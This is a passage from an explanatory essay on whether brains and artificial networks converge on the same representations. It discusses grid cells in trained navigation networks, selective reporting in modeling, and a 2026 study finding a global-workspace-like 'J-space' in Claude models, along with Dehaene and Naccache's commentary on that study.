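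A plateau in how closely models resemble the brain could be due to the limits of the recordings. People also do most of their reasoning outside the brain's language network, so a model that reasons better needn't resemble that network more. A decline in resemblance is harder to explain in these ways. If an artificial network gets better at recognizing objects while becoming less like the brain region that recognizes them, then at least one good solution differs from the brain's.

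### Grid cells and the modelers' choices

Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. Each of these neurons becomes active at many places as the animal moves around, and the places form a triangular grid. The cells probably help the animal keep track of where it is. From 2018 onwards, several groups trained artificial networks to track position from speed and direction, and found units with grid-like activity. Since nobody had programmed the grids, this looked like good evidence that the task leads to the brain's solution.

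In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids developed depended on how the modelers represented the right answer. Networks that had to output their coordinates usually learned the task without grids. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that are active around one location. Grids appeared in these networks when each simulated cell was also suppressed in a ring around its location. The width of the ring affected the spacing of the grid, so the modelers had in effect supplied much of the pattern they later found.

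Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory already predicted which settings would produce grids. If so, the networks without grids don't refute the theory. But both sides then agree that tracking position is not enough to produce grids. A defender of convergence also has to show that the additional conditions hold in real brains, or that any good navigator would need them.

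The dispute shows how selective reporting can create apparent convergence without anyone being dishonest. If 5 percent of settings produce brain-like units, a laboratory that tries 50 has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If it publishes the success and mentions the other settings only briefly, readers may think the result was almost inevitable. Laboratories can prevent this by reporting what proportion of the networks that solved the task also developed the feature.

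### A global workspace in a language model

The most ambitious comparison looks at how a whole system organizes information. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the few pieces of information that enter the brain's shared workspace become available to all its specialized parts. A person can then talk about them, keep them in mind and reason with them, while most other processing stays unconscious. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, think the brain shares this information through neurons whose long fibers connect distant regions.

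In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in their Claude models (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They looked for patterns of activity that, on average across a thousand varied texts, make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. It can contain words the model never writes. For example, when the researchers told a model to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared.

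Changing these patterns changed the model's reasoning. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It apparently used the J-space to answer questions about the language but not to write in it, much as people can do familiar things without thinking about them.

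The paper reports three structural signs of a workspace:

- **Location.** The J-space has meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output.
- **Limited capacity.** It typically contains about 25 active word patterns at a time, which account for less than 10 percent of the variation in activity. When a model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six are present at once.
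- **Broadcasting.** The network's next layer amplifies J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones. A few of the components that carry information from one word to another seem to specialize in them. With those components switched off, the model noticed a concept that researchers had planted in its activity only 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

The network also showed something like ignition, the sudden change in brain activity that occurs when a person becomes aware of a faint signal. The researchers blended the inputs for two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but around the layer where the workspace begins, the network switched sharply to one country or the other.

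Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. People can keep only three or four things in working memory, compared with 25 word patterns in the J-space, though those patterns may describe just a few ideas. The brain's workspace probably uses specialized neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. The brain's workspace also uses loops to keep information active. A transformer has no loops within its layers, though its successive layers and the words it feeds back to itself may partly serve the same function. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge the lack of loops, and they found no clearly separate specialized processes competing for access to the J-space.

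This is better evidence of convergence than a similarity score, because the team changed the representations and saw the effects the theory predicts. Nobody had designed the models to have a workspace, either. But the researchers started from the theory and looked for the features it names, and a different theory might have led them to notice other resemblances. They were also studying their own company's models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited the outside experts to comment, and Dehaene and Naccache say their questions influenced the paper before it was finished. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start towards independent confirmation.

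The cause of the resemblance is also uncertain. A shared workspace may be a good solution for any system that has to use the same information in many ways. Alternatively, the models may have acquired it from human text. Researchers could look for a workspace in a capable network that had learned only from games or simulated worlds. They would need a different method, since the J-space is defined by words.

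### What convergence would show

If brains and very different machines did arrive at the same representations, the likely reason would be that the world or the task allows few good ones. Two surveyors who map the same city, one on foot and one from satellite photographs, should get the same distances between its churches. Similarly, shared representations would be evidence about the world or the task, but they wouldn't show that an intelligent system has to work like a brain.

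Convergence between brains and artificial networks would support the claim that high intelligence requires particular representations. It would count against the claim that intelligence requires a particular architecture or history, because each match would show a different design reaching the same solution. The evidence for convergence is most convincing when the systems have little in common, such as a brain and a transformer. The similar circuits of birds and mammals are weaker evidence because both groups evolved them from inherited parts.

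If every capable system converges on brain-like representations, engineers don't need to copy them from the brain, because training will produce them. Copying could still save time or data, but it would be necessary only if ordinary training repeatedly failed to produce a representation that some task required. So far, comparisons between brains and artificial networks haven't identified such a representation.
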